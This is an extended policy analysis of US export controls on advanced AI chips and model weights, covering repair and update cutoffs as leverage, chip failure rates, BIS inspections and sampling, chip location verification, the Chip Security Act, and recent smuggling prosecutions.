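The main argument for a new control is that the current rules protect chips but not model weights, which are more valuable. A Malaysian company needs a license for a few hundred chips, while an American developer can send the weights of its best closed model to a badly secured site nearby without approval. If China obtained those weights, it would have a model that the chip controls are meant to stop it from training.

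If a developer's model weights are stolen, the developer loses sales, but the United States may also face a better-equipped foreign military or new cyberattacks. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on security. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a foreign launch to secure the site may lose customers to one that does not. A minimum security standard for all developers would remove that disadvantage.

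The strongest argument against requiring licenses to export weights is that the rule would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can inspect servers, but weights cross borders as encrypted data without going through customs, so BIS would depend on companies to report their own transfers. Honest developers would spend time on license applications, but the rule wouldn't stop spy services, which would ignore it. Claiming jurisdiction over models trained abroad would also irritate allies, and BIS has few ways to find out what foreign companies have trained.

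The 10^26 threshold has also become a worse way to identify the models that need protection. Training budgets keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, including many no longer near the frontier. A developer with better methods can stay below it and still build a dangerous model. If open models come close to the best closed ones, controls on weights protect only a short lead, and the drafted exemption would leave very few models covered.

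These objections are stronger against a worldwide license requirement than against security rules for the sites. BIS could let developers choose where they store weights and require only that each foreign site holding a leading closed model meet a published standard and undergo an outside test every year. Supplement No. 10 is a reasonable starting point for that standard. BIS would need to add limits on copies and administrators, cap each site's total output, and choose the covered models by what they can do rather than by how long they took to train.

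Such a rule would cover American cloud companies that no longer need chip licenses, where the present gap is widest. These companies would have to let outside testers examine their security and accept that some cheap sites do not qualify. An export rule would not cover copies of weights stored in the United States, so Congress would have to act if it wanted the same protection at home.

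## Spare parts, repairs and software updates as leverage

If an operator breaks its promises, or its government seizes the data center, the chips stay where they are, but the United States may still be able to stop their maker from supplying spare parts, repairs and software updates. The longer the chips can run without these, the less pressure a cutoff puts on the operator.

### What a delivered chip still needs

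AI chips run hot around the clock and can fail, as can the memory, power supplies, network cards and cooling equipment they depend on. Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Operators can wait a long time for service. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI accelerators where the schedules of outside service providers were the main limit on how quickly broken servers returned to use.

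The maker also supplies *firmware*, the built-in software that controls the hardware, and *drivers*, which let other programs use the chip. It updates both to fix faults and close security holes. Some operators pay for software that manages the chips or divides them among customers.

New chips need this help most. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 Nvidia B200s used to train a Korean language model in 2025, describes persistent compatibility problems in the first months. A widely used programming tool did not yet support the version of Nvidia's software the chips required.

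### Which kinds of support need a license

A replacement advanced chip generally needs a license wherever the original did. The EAR contains license exceptions for replacing parts one for one in lawfully exported equipment and for some software updates, but an exporter has to check whether it can use them for advanced chips in the country concerned. Fans, cables and power supplies mostly need no license for Malaysia or the Gulf, unless the recipient is on the Entity List.

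The EAR usually covers firmware and management tools that a maker gives only to its customers, though these may not need a license. Software that anyone may download and pass on is usually exempt. The November 2026 remote access rule also covers software related to advanced chips, so a data center with large Chinese customers might need a license for updates as well as for hardware.

The EAR mainly controls goods, software and technology rather than labor, so a technician who replaces a fan in Johor normally exports nothing. However, two of the ten general prohibitions in BIS's *Part 736* apply to the work itself. General Prohibition Seven forbids Americans from doing maintenance or other work that they know will support certain weapons programs, or military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. General Prohibition Ten applies to people of any nationality and depends on the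 item's history.

### How General Prohibition Ten stops repairs

General Prohibition Ten, the basis of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, also covers repairs. Anyone who knows that an export violation involving an item has occurred or is about to occur may not service it "in whole or in part", and no license exception applies. A matching BIS rule forbids negotiating to arrange such work.

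If a Malaysian operator sells 500 H100s to a company in Shenzhen without a license, neither Nvidia nor a Malaysian repair firm may legally repair those chips once it knows about the sale, although Nvidia is much more likely to comply. The restriction still applies if the Shenzhen company resells the chips to someone who doesn't know their origin.

The prohibition can also apply to chips that never move. Breaking a license condition is a violation, so if an operator lets a barred customer use its chips, it may become illegal for anyone who knows about this to service them. On a literal reading, a late report could have the same effect. BIS can authorize repairs in such cases, and refusing them over a paperwork error would make little sense.

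But General Prohibition Ten does not cover lawfully exported chips just because their operator is now in a dispute with the US government. Revoking the license would stop further deliveries under it, but would not make the installed chips unlawful. To cut off support for them, BIS would need another measure, such as adding the operator to the Entity List. Even a listing would mainly restrict parts and non-public software, so the chipmaker might still be allowed to give some advice.

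### What stops at once and what wears out

| Support withdrawn | Effect on the operator | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| New chips and warranty replacements | No growth, and fewer working chips after each failure | Deliveries stop at once; the losses build up over years |
| The maker's engineers | Slower diagnosis of difficult faults | At once |
| Licensed software | Some features or programs may stop | When the license expires |
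| Security fixes | More known holes for hackers to use | Weeks to months |
| New drivers and firmware | Growing trouble with new programs; old faults remain | Months to years |

Withholding spare parts, repairs or software updates does not switch off a working chip, which will still run the same models with its existing driver. But a bank or hospital might leave a cloud service that can no longer fix security holes, so a commercial operator could lose customers long before it lost many chips. An army running its own models on a closed network is much less vulnerable to this pressure.

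*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a firmware bug that made storage drives in Meta's servers stop accepting new data. Meta's systems found and removed the affected servers. At a site without updates, a similar bug might quickly disable many servers, and spare parts with the same firmware would not help.

### How quickly 35,000 chips would dwindle

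The newest large set of failure data, from the same Meta paper, covers a training run on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42. Assuming eight chips per server, a site with that many chips would have 4,375 servers and, at Meta's rate, about ten interruptions a day, or 3,670 a year.

Most interruptions do not destroy a chip. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions, of which 214 (32 percent) involved the chip's memory, computing units, or temperature control and sensors. If every interruption of this kind permanently disabled one chip, the site would lose about 1,160 chips in the first year, or 3.3 percent. If every hardware-related interruption (78 percent of the total) did so, the site would lose about 2,870, or 8.2 percent.

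Published studies differ on how many failures need new hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites one in which restarting the job on the same hardware solved 22.7 percent of failures, and another in which it solved 73 percent. At the site Lablup studied, all ten chip failures with an identified error code were of types for which Nvidia prescribes a restart, reset or reboot.

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate. The researchers ran 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s for a year without vendor support and had 58 incidents, but replaced only eight devices: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one AI chip. *ReviveMoE* (2026) gives a higher rate, citing IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor.

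The table assumes a constant failure rate, no spare chips and no outside repairs. It also assumes that the operator moves working parts between servers, so a failed chip does not leave the other chips in its server idle.

| Assumed loss of chips | Basis | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 percent a year | One chip in 128, from Cao and colleagues | 34,700 | 34,200 | 33,700 |
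| 3.3 percent a year | Chip faults in Meta's run | 33,800 | 31,600 | 29,600 |
| 8.2 percent a year | All hardware interruptions in Meta's run | 32,100 | 27,100 | 22,800 |
| 2 percent a month | Low end of IBM's range | 27,500 | 16,900 | 10,400 |

A loss of 3 to 8 percent a year seems most plausible. The IBM case probably overstates the loss because it counts every hardware failure as a lost chip, even those an operator could repair. The V100 case probably understates it because Cao and colleagues tested their used chips first and removed the weak ones.

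Meta's own figures leave some doubt about the rate. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, which implies a failure rate per chip about 2.8 times that of the 32,000-chip run. If chip faults made up the same share of failures, the annual loss would be about 9 percent. Lockwood's figures for Meta's earlier Llama 3 run give almost the same result. In that run, faulty chips and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips.

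G42's approval was for GB300s, which are newer and may fail more often than the chips in these studies. *Leto* cites a finding that H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, possibly because the H100s have more memory. Failures could also become more common as the chips age. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

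Even so, a cutoff would weaken a seized site only slowly. After losing 8.2 percent of its GB300s a year for three years, the site could still complete a frontier training run in about four weeks, compared with 22 days with all 35,000, if the operator kept the remaining chips running as efficiently as before.

That would be difficult, because a failed chip can stop an entire training job. Some faults also corrupt results without an obvious error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to only seven servers, and finding the causes took hours to days. An operator without help from the maker's engineers might search for longer or keep training on bad calculations. Serving customers with a finished model is easier to sustain, because each lost chip mainly reduces capacity.

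### How an operator could hold out

An operator that expects a dispute can buy spares beforehand. To cover three years of losses, the 35,000-chip site would need about 3,400 spare chips at the 3.3 percent rate, or 7,900 at 8.2 percent. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that big clusters need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to keep working through failures, so large sites may already have some of these spares.

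A license with a quantity limit makes stockpiling harder, because each chip kept as a spare is one the operator cannot use. The UAE list of July 2026 has no such limit, so G42 could build a reserve while it remains on the list. That would weaken any later threat to withhold parts.

Operators can also take parts from broken servers. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, seven of the eight replaced devices were ordinary processors and network cards, which are much easier to buy than AI chips. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. An operator might keep many of its other servers running by dismantling the few worst ones for parts.

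In July 2025, BNN Bloomberg found about a dozen firms in China repairing restricted Nvidia chips, which Nvidia itself cannot legally repair or replace there. One firm in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers, and another could repair up to 200 a month. Together they could repair up to 8,400 chips a year, several times the number that a 35,000-chip site would probably lose. The larger firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair. At the higher price, repairing all 2,870 chips in the 8.2 percent case would cost about $8 million a year, less than 1 percent of the roughly $1 billion that all the site's chips cost.

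These shops mostly worked on A100s and H100s. Newer chips may be harder to fix, and some broken chips are beyond repair. The shops also can't replace Nvidia's software support, because its chips check that firmware carries the company's digital signature. Nvidia told BNN Bloomberg that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the demand for repairs suggests that many Chinese owners disagree.

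Losing software updates matters less for older chips, because the maker has usually fixed their worst faults already. Cao and colleagues wrote their own program for running language models on the V100, a chip from 2018. The program ran a model with 70 billion parameters, which is too large for a single V100, but eight B200s were about 25 times as fast as all 128 V100s.

### What happened with chipmaking equipment

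The closest precedent is the servicing of chipmaking machines. In October 2022, BIS restricted Americans' support for advanced chip production in China. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuit patterns, told its American staff to stop servicing Chinese customers. The American equipment makers Lam Research and KLA withdrew engineers from YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker. YMTC kept producing chips and turned increasingly to Chinese equipment.

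Congress is considering a much broader cutoff, the MATCH Act, which would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, responded in November 2026 that if ASML left its Chinese customers' plants, others would immediately service the machines under another brand, as 王 (2026) reports in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, and the plants using their equipment were still running.

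Fouquet has a reason to play down the effect of a ban, since ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of its sales this year. A plant can also keep running while it wastes more silicon or produces fewer good chips, and Fouquet gave no figures on this. But his account fits what happened at YMTC. It is discouraging for anyone who hopes to disable a data center this way, because AI chips have no moving parts, unlike ASML's machines, which have many and need frequent adjustment.

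Fouquet also warned that ASML would lose track of the machines, because it learns their condition by servicing them. Nvidia learns about data centers in the same way. A request for a replacement chip includes a serial number, an address and a description of the fault, which can help investigators notice that a server has moved. Cutting off support for every suspicious operator would end these requests when BIS most needed the information.

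### China's questions about remote shutdown

A hidden off switch would work much faster than withholding parts. On July 31, 2025, China's cyber regulator said it had met with Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China under earlier US limits. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that unnamed American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. At the time, members of Congress were proposing to require location checks on exported chips.

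Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied a few days later, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese, he denied that the company's chips had any of these features and argued that they never should, because hackers could find a built-in switch and use it. He compared a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have serious flaws.

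Nvidia had commercial reasons to give this answer, because it wanted to sell in China and was opposing new requirements in Washington. Outsiders also can't easily prove that a complex chip has no hidden function. But the regulator's quoted statement contains no technical evidence of a switch. If Nvidia is right, the United States cannot turn off a seized data center through the chips.

Nvidia says it distributes fixes with the user's knowledge and consent, so an operator who fears sabotage can refuse them, even if the fear is unfounded. That operator then runs old software with known security holes, as it would if the United States cut off updates.

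### Whether the threat is worth making

A threat to withhold support can discourage buyers who have done nothing wrong. Fouquet argues that customers who expect to lose access to a technology develop their own sooner. Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same prediction about the MATCH Act. Malaysia's government, for example, might reasonably prefer a slower Huawei chip for a hospital system if it thought a trade dispute could end support for the American one.

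Withholding new chips is a stronger threat than withholding parts. Harithas cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. If that continues, new chips will be about three times as fast after three years. By then, an unserviced site would have lost 10 to 23 percent of its chips in the two cases based on Meta's data. An operator that competes for customers would therefore be hurt much more by missing the next generation of chips than by broken servers, though a government that seized the site to train one powerful model might not care about either loss.

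The United States could reduce the harm to trust by publishing the circumstances in which it would end support, such as diversion, seizure of a site or a serious breach of a license. General Prohibition Ten already covers many of these cases, but buyers can't tell whether the United States would also cut them off over an unrelated dispute. Promising to keep supplying security fixes to hospitals and other civilian services would reassure buyers further and only slightly weaken its leverage over operators that want more chips.

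## Reports, inspections and penalties

The United States can withhold parts or refuse new licenses only if it learns that an operator has broken its promises. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to check approved data centers through regular reports, outside certification and its own inspections. It never put that plan into effect, and the current published rules require much less checking after delivery.

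### The reporting cycle in Supplement No. 10

Every February 1 and August 1, a validated end user (VEU) would have reported the advanced chips at each of its facilities to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under paragraph 10 of Supplement No. 10, the report had to list the number and type of chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries had bought, moved and installed. It also had to cover chips that had arrived but were not yet running, and those the company had lost, broken, relocated or sold.

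A dishonest site manager could easily sell working chips and report them as scrap. At the failure rates in Meta's data, a site with 35,000 chips would lose roughly 1,160 to 2,870 a year to faults, enough to hide the sale of 350. To catch this, an inspector would need the disposal records as well as a count of the chips.

BIS seems to have made a mistake by not asking for serial numbers, which would have let it compare each report with the manufacturer's shipping records and notice if the same chip appeared at two sites. The wording on installed chips also seems to contain an error. Read literally, it leaves out every country except the United States and its 18 listed allies. The omitted countries include Malaysia and the Gulf states, where BIS worried most about diversion. BIS presumably meant to include them, since the same paragraph calls for a "complete" accounting.

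A Universal VEU had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a country it had not mentioned before. BIS could then require a license or add conditions. Sixty days is probably enough time for someone from the nearest US embassy to visit the new site. But a Universal VEU that moved chips within a country, such as from Kuala Lumpur to Johor in Malaysia, only had to report the move in its next half-yearly count.

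The assessor who certified the site's security each year had to have FedRAMP accreditation and to have already certified a cloud provider at the FedRAMP High level. The certificate covered computer and physical security, but not the number of chips or who the customers were. BIS could have asked the assessor to count a sample of chips during the same visit at little extra cost.

Paragraph 11 required the company to monitor its own compliance and tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a condition. It had to keep its records for five years, hand them over on request, and cooperate when BIS audited its records or buildings. Under paragraph 19, a company that broke the conditions could lose its VEU status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse it further chips. A company that discovered its own breach would therefore have had a strong reason not to report it. BIS's general enforcement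 policy gives credit for voluntary disclosure, but Supplement No. 10 contained no promise of credit.

### What the published rules require now

| | Supplement No. 10, as drafted | H200 rule for China | US companies in the five added countries | UAE list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports after delivery | Chip counts twice a year | No regular reports | Monthly reports | No regular reports |
| Outside check | Annual security certificate | Laboratory test before export | None stated | None stated |
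| Access for US officials | Operator must cooperate with audits | No stated right to enter | None stated | None stated |

Individual licenses may require more than this. Nobody outside the negotiations knows, for example, whether G42 and Humain had to count their chips every month or every year.

Record-keeping requirements have changed least. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already require companies to keep export records for five years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security includes this duty in the paperwork estimate for the H200 rule. Supplement No. 10 would have gone further by requiring a foreign operator to agree in advance to inspections of its records and buildings.

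The monthly reports on exempt American companies' chips may cover only new shipments, so they are not necessarily stricter than twice-yearly counts of installed chips. In its summary of the November 2026 remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says data centers must investigate their customers but does not mention regular reports on those customers.

### How an end-use check works

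BIS calls an inspection of a foreign buyer an *end-use check*. A *pre-license check* takes place before BIS decides on an application, and a *post-shipment verification* after the goods arrive. Export control officers, BIS employees posted to US embassies and consulates, do much of this work. BIS also sends teams of agents from the United States, and other commercial staff at embassies carry out some checks.

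The officer selects a transaction, contacts the recipient company and arranges a visit. There, the officer checks that the company exists and does the business it described, compares the goods with the shipping papers, and asks how the company uses them. If the officer cannot confirm that the company is reliable, BIS can refuse its next license or put it on the Unverified List, which restricts its trade in American goods.

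An American officer has no police powers in Johor or Abu Dhabi, so entry depends on the company's promises and the host government's consent. In China, the Commerce Ministry has to agree to each visit and its officials come along, so inspections can't be a surprise. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS can add a Chinese company to the Unverified List if the Chinese government prevents a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after another 60. This gives the government a reason to cooperate, but a company could empty a data center in less than 120 days.

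In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that over three years the Commerce Department had carried out post-shipment checks for only about 6 percent of the licenses it had approved for countries of concern. Officials often did not check whether the recipient was following the license conditions. Some officials lacked the technical training to do so, and some recipients did not know about the conditions.

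Those findings are old, and BIS has since sent more officers abroad, but the conditions have also become much harder to check. An officer can see whether a machine tool is in the right factory, but finding out whether a Malaysian cloud company has misidentified the owner of its largest customer requires an accountant and a network engineer, and probably takes several weeks.

### Officers, employees and money

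In 2025, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Gulf has an officer in the United Arab Emirates. Both regions trade in many other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts and electronics, so these officers cannot spend all their time on data centers.

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2025 to write rules, review licenses and investigate violations worldwide. It completed about 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, across all types of products. Congress raised its budget from $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to about $235 million in fiscal year 2026. The 2026 budget equals the cost of about 8,000 GB300s at the price implied by G42's approval.

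Bureaucracy Times rightly points out that the November 2026 rule does not establish how much of the diversion problem new licenses can solve compared with better enforcement of existing controls. Each new license requirement gives BIS applications to review, and the staff who review them are not inspecting data centers. A few more officers in Southeast Asia would cost very little compared with the chips they would check.

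### How many chips an inspector must check

An officer who visits a site with 35,000 chips does not have to examine them all. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and the officer checks *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, each random check has a 99 percent chance of finding the chip where it should be. The chance that all 300 checks find their chips is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the officer has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.1 percent are missing, that chance falls to 26 percent with the same 300 checks.

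| Share missing | Missing chips out of 35,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1,750 | almost 100 percent | about 60 |
| 1 percent | 350 | 95 percent | about 300 |
| 0.5 percent | 175 | 78 percent | about 600 |
| 0.1 percent | 35 | 26 percent | about 3,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, as long as the site has many more chips than the sample. Three hundred checks work nearly as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 35,000, so large data centers need fewer checks per chip.

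If each check takes ten minutes, 300 checks take one officer 50 hours, which is more than a working week. Checking 3,000 chips would take three months. An officer who makes four visits and checks a new random sample of 300 chips each time has a 70 percent chance of detecting a 0.1 percent loss, provided nobody replaces the missing chips between visits.

At a single site with 35,000 GB300s, it may be acceptable to miss a loss of 0.1 percent, or 35 chips. Those chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2.1 million, well below the 12 million TPP that an operator may rent to Chinese customers without a license. A 1 percent loss, which 300 checks usually find, is 350 chips with about 21 million TPP. But if a hundred such sites each lost 0.1 percent, they would lose 3,500 chips in total.

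The sample also has to be random. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, and checking all 288 chips in four racks would be convenient, but it would have only a 4 percent chance of detecting a smuggler who had removed five complete racks out of about 486. Checking one chip in each of 300 different racks would almost certainly detect the loss, as would walking past every rack.

The officer should choose which chips to inspect from the manufacturer's list of what it shipped to the site. A dishonest operator can leave stolen chips off its own list, and an officer who relied on that list would not discover that they were missing.

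### Why a count does not identify the user

Checking all 35,000 chips would still not reveal who was using them, because a chip stays in the same rack and has the same serial number whether it is rented to a company in Shanghai or a bank in Singapore.

To find a hidden customer, an inspector has to examine the contracts, payments, ownership documents and login records behind each account, rather than the machines. At a site with 35,000 GB300s, at most about 175 customers can each rent more than 200 chips, roughly the number needed to exceed the 12 million TPP threshold. A team could investigate all of them, starting with the largest.

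A customer could split its rental among several companies to stay out of that group. The inspector would then have to look for smaller accounts that share an address, a source of payment or a pattern of use. This work resembles a money laundering investigation, and an officer trained to look for missing goods may not be suited to it.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can prove its location would reduce the need for inspection visits. In the method G42 may use, a trusted server times a chip's reply, and the chip can be at most 150 kilometers away for each millisecond of delay. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so a cheaper computer in Singapore cannot answer in its place.

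A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can seem farther away than it is, but not closer, unless someone extracts its key. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip has not gone far but poor at finding one that has, because a slow reply could mean either that the chip is in Shenzhen or that the network in Johor is busy.

The method also has limited precision because signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delay. It could not distinguish Johor from neighboring Singapore. A data center in northern Thailand would need a server close by because the Chinese border is less than 300 kilometers away.

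The check also does not work if the chip is offline. A smuggled chip on a closed network will stop responding, but so will a broken chip or one in a storeroom. BIS would need a rule for how long a chip may go without responding before the operator has to produce it. Even so, an officer with time for 300 checks would do much better to start with a list of unresponsive chips than with a random sample.

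### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips are performing across data centers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that this monitoring could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling.

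According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use software that can track processors for US government audits. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

This software requirement may prove to be the most useful new check on foreign operators, because Nvidia can apply it through its sales contracts without waiting for Congress or BIS. It also covers the kind of company that has caused the most concern. But it appears to leave out many other owners, such as universities, governments and the large American cloud companies. Nvidia also receives the software's reports on its own customers, and it has a commercial interest in trusting those customers.

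Customers know about Fleet Intelligence, unlike the hidden tracking that China accused Nvidia of building into its chips. A smuggler can therefore leave it off. Nvidia would then see that the chips had stopped reporting, and someone would have to search for them in person.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill's sponsor, Huizenga, in *UNANIMOUS*.

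Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the department could accept periodic inspections or inventories, location checks by signal delay, or other methods, so a device in the chip was not the only option. It could also accept written confirmation from a US-headquartered company that all its chips were accounted for, if the department found that the company kept secure control of them. American cloud companies could therefore have met the requirement with paperwork, while local operators would have needed inspections or tracking.

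An amendment prepared in August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required chips to have a mechanism that "permits location verification" before they could be exported. The weaker version that the committee passed in March 2026 would require reliable verification of whether someone has diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The department would have a year to impose the requirement.

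Exporters would also have to report suspected diversion, a duty that the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* emphasizes in arguing for the bill. Such reports could matter as much as the location checks, because suppliers often notice diversion before officials do.

#### Arguments over feasibility and cost

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had said in technical discussions that the company could of course do the tracking, according to Newsroom America. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence still makes it harder for the industry to argue that tracking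 is impossible.

Some companies support the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which companies rejected the claim that tracking would hurt American sales abroad. Supporters argue that exporters could sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without fearing that the chips would go on to China. This argument would be stronger if the bill offered something in return, such as an exemption from the license requirement for buyers whose chips regularly prove their location.

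Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The sampling arithmetic assumes that nobody can prepare for the visit. An operator that knows the date can temporarily borrow chips from another site or return rented-out servers to the racks. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait. The delay seems less serious for the inspections than for new software, which needs testing.

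Another gap is that the requirement applies only when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred. Chips already in foreign data centers would not need a mechanism unless they moved or changed hands, so hundreds of thousands of H100s and H200s would remain outside the system for the rest of their useful lives.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees to write the regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. These hires would increase the agency's staff by less than 2 percent. Ten people could not carry out inspections worldwide, so if the Commerce Department chose inspections as its main mechanism, it would have to rely on private auditors or on the companies' own word.

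#### Where the bill stands

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's endorsement as the last approval the lawmakers needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law, although its final wording could still change.

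One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for some advanced chips. Foster wants to go further than any of the three bills. He plans to propose next year that advanced chips need a license to operate, and a system would verify the license before a chip could connect. That would deal with chips that stop responding, but it would also create the kind of switch that Nvidia has argued hackers could exploit.

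### How smuggling cases come to light

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia chips. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide the contents and destination of the shipments. The scheme received more than $50 million in payments that investigators traced to China.

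Prosecutors charged two other men in related cases. They alleged that one group had bought chips through intermediaries and replaced Nvidia's labels in American warehouses with those of an invented company called Sandkyan. They also alleged that one of the men had helped devise a story to persuade the authorities to release chips they had detained. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

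The chips in this scheme were in American warehouses, and the paperwork named false customers. No foreign data center that had promised to follow security conditions was involved. Half-yearly counts at approved sites would have missed the scheme because no approved site was missing chips. The evidence came from payments, shipping papers and detained goods.

A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. According to the prosecutors, the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia and then to China, and the conspirators set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the Chip Security Act new urgency.

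If that is true, an auditor who only counts boxes in racks can check every one and find nothing missing. To detect a dummy, the auditor has to turn the machine on and have the chip sign a message with its secret key, or at least run a program that only a real chip could finish in time. Either test adds little time to an inspection, but requires equipment and training that an export control officer may not have.

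The Megaspeed investigation also depended on sales records, which investigators requested from the supplier, Nvidia. Public cases are a biased sample because they exclude smugglers who made fewer mistakes. Still, they suggest that BIS would learn more from comparing the records of chipmakers, server makers, shippers and banks than from requiring another report from the operator. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China, Faisal reports.

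### Penalties in law and in practice

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who willfully violates the EAR faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum civil penalty is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a shipment worth $1 billion, roughly the value of G42's approval, the maximum would be $2 billion.

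Penalties have generally been much lower than the legal maximum. BIS's largest penalty not tied to a criminal case was against Seagate, an American hard drive maker, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei with drives worth about $1.1 billion. The fine was less than a third of the sales and about a seventh of the legal maximum. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Cadence, a chip design software company, agreed in 2025 to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties for sales to a Chinese military university.

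All three are American companies that sold products to listed Chinese buyers. BIS does not appear to have publicly fined a foreign data center for breaking a license condition, such as by admitting an unauthorized technician or serving an undisclosed customer. Operators may have complied, BIS may have settled breaches privately when operators applied for their next license, or nobody may have checked closely enough to find any breaches.

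Losing access to chips is a much more credible threat than a fine for an operator with no American assets. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that foreign companies involved in evasion could go on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. A temporary ban is more useful for ordinary breaches because BIS can lift it once the operator has corrected the problem. An Entity List designation often lasts for years and gives the company little reason to cooperate. Supplement No. 10 also allowed a more limited penalty, since BIS could have withdrawn a company's approval in one country without affecting its sites elsewhere.
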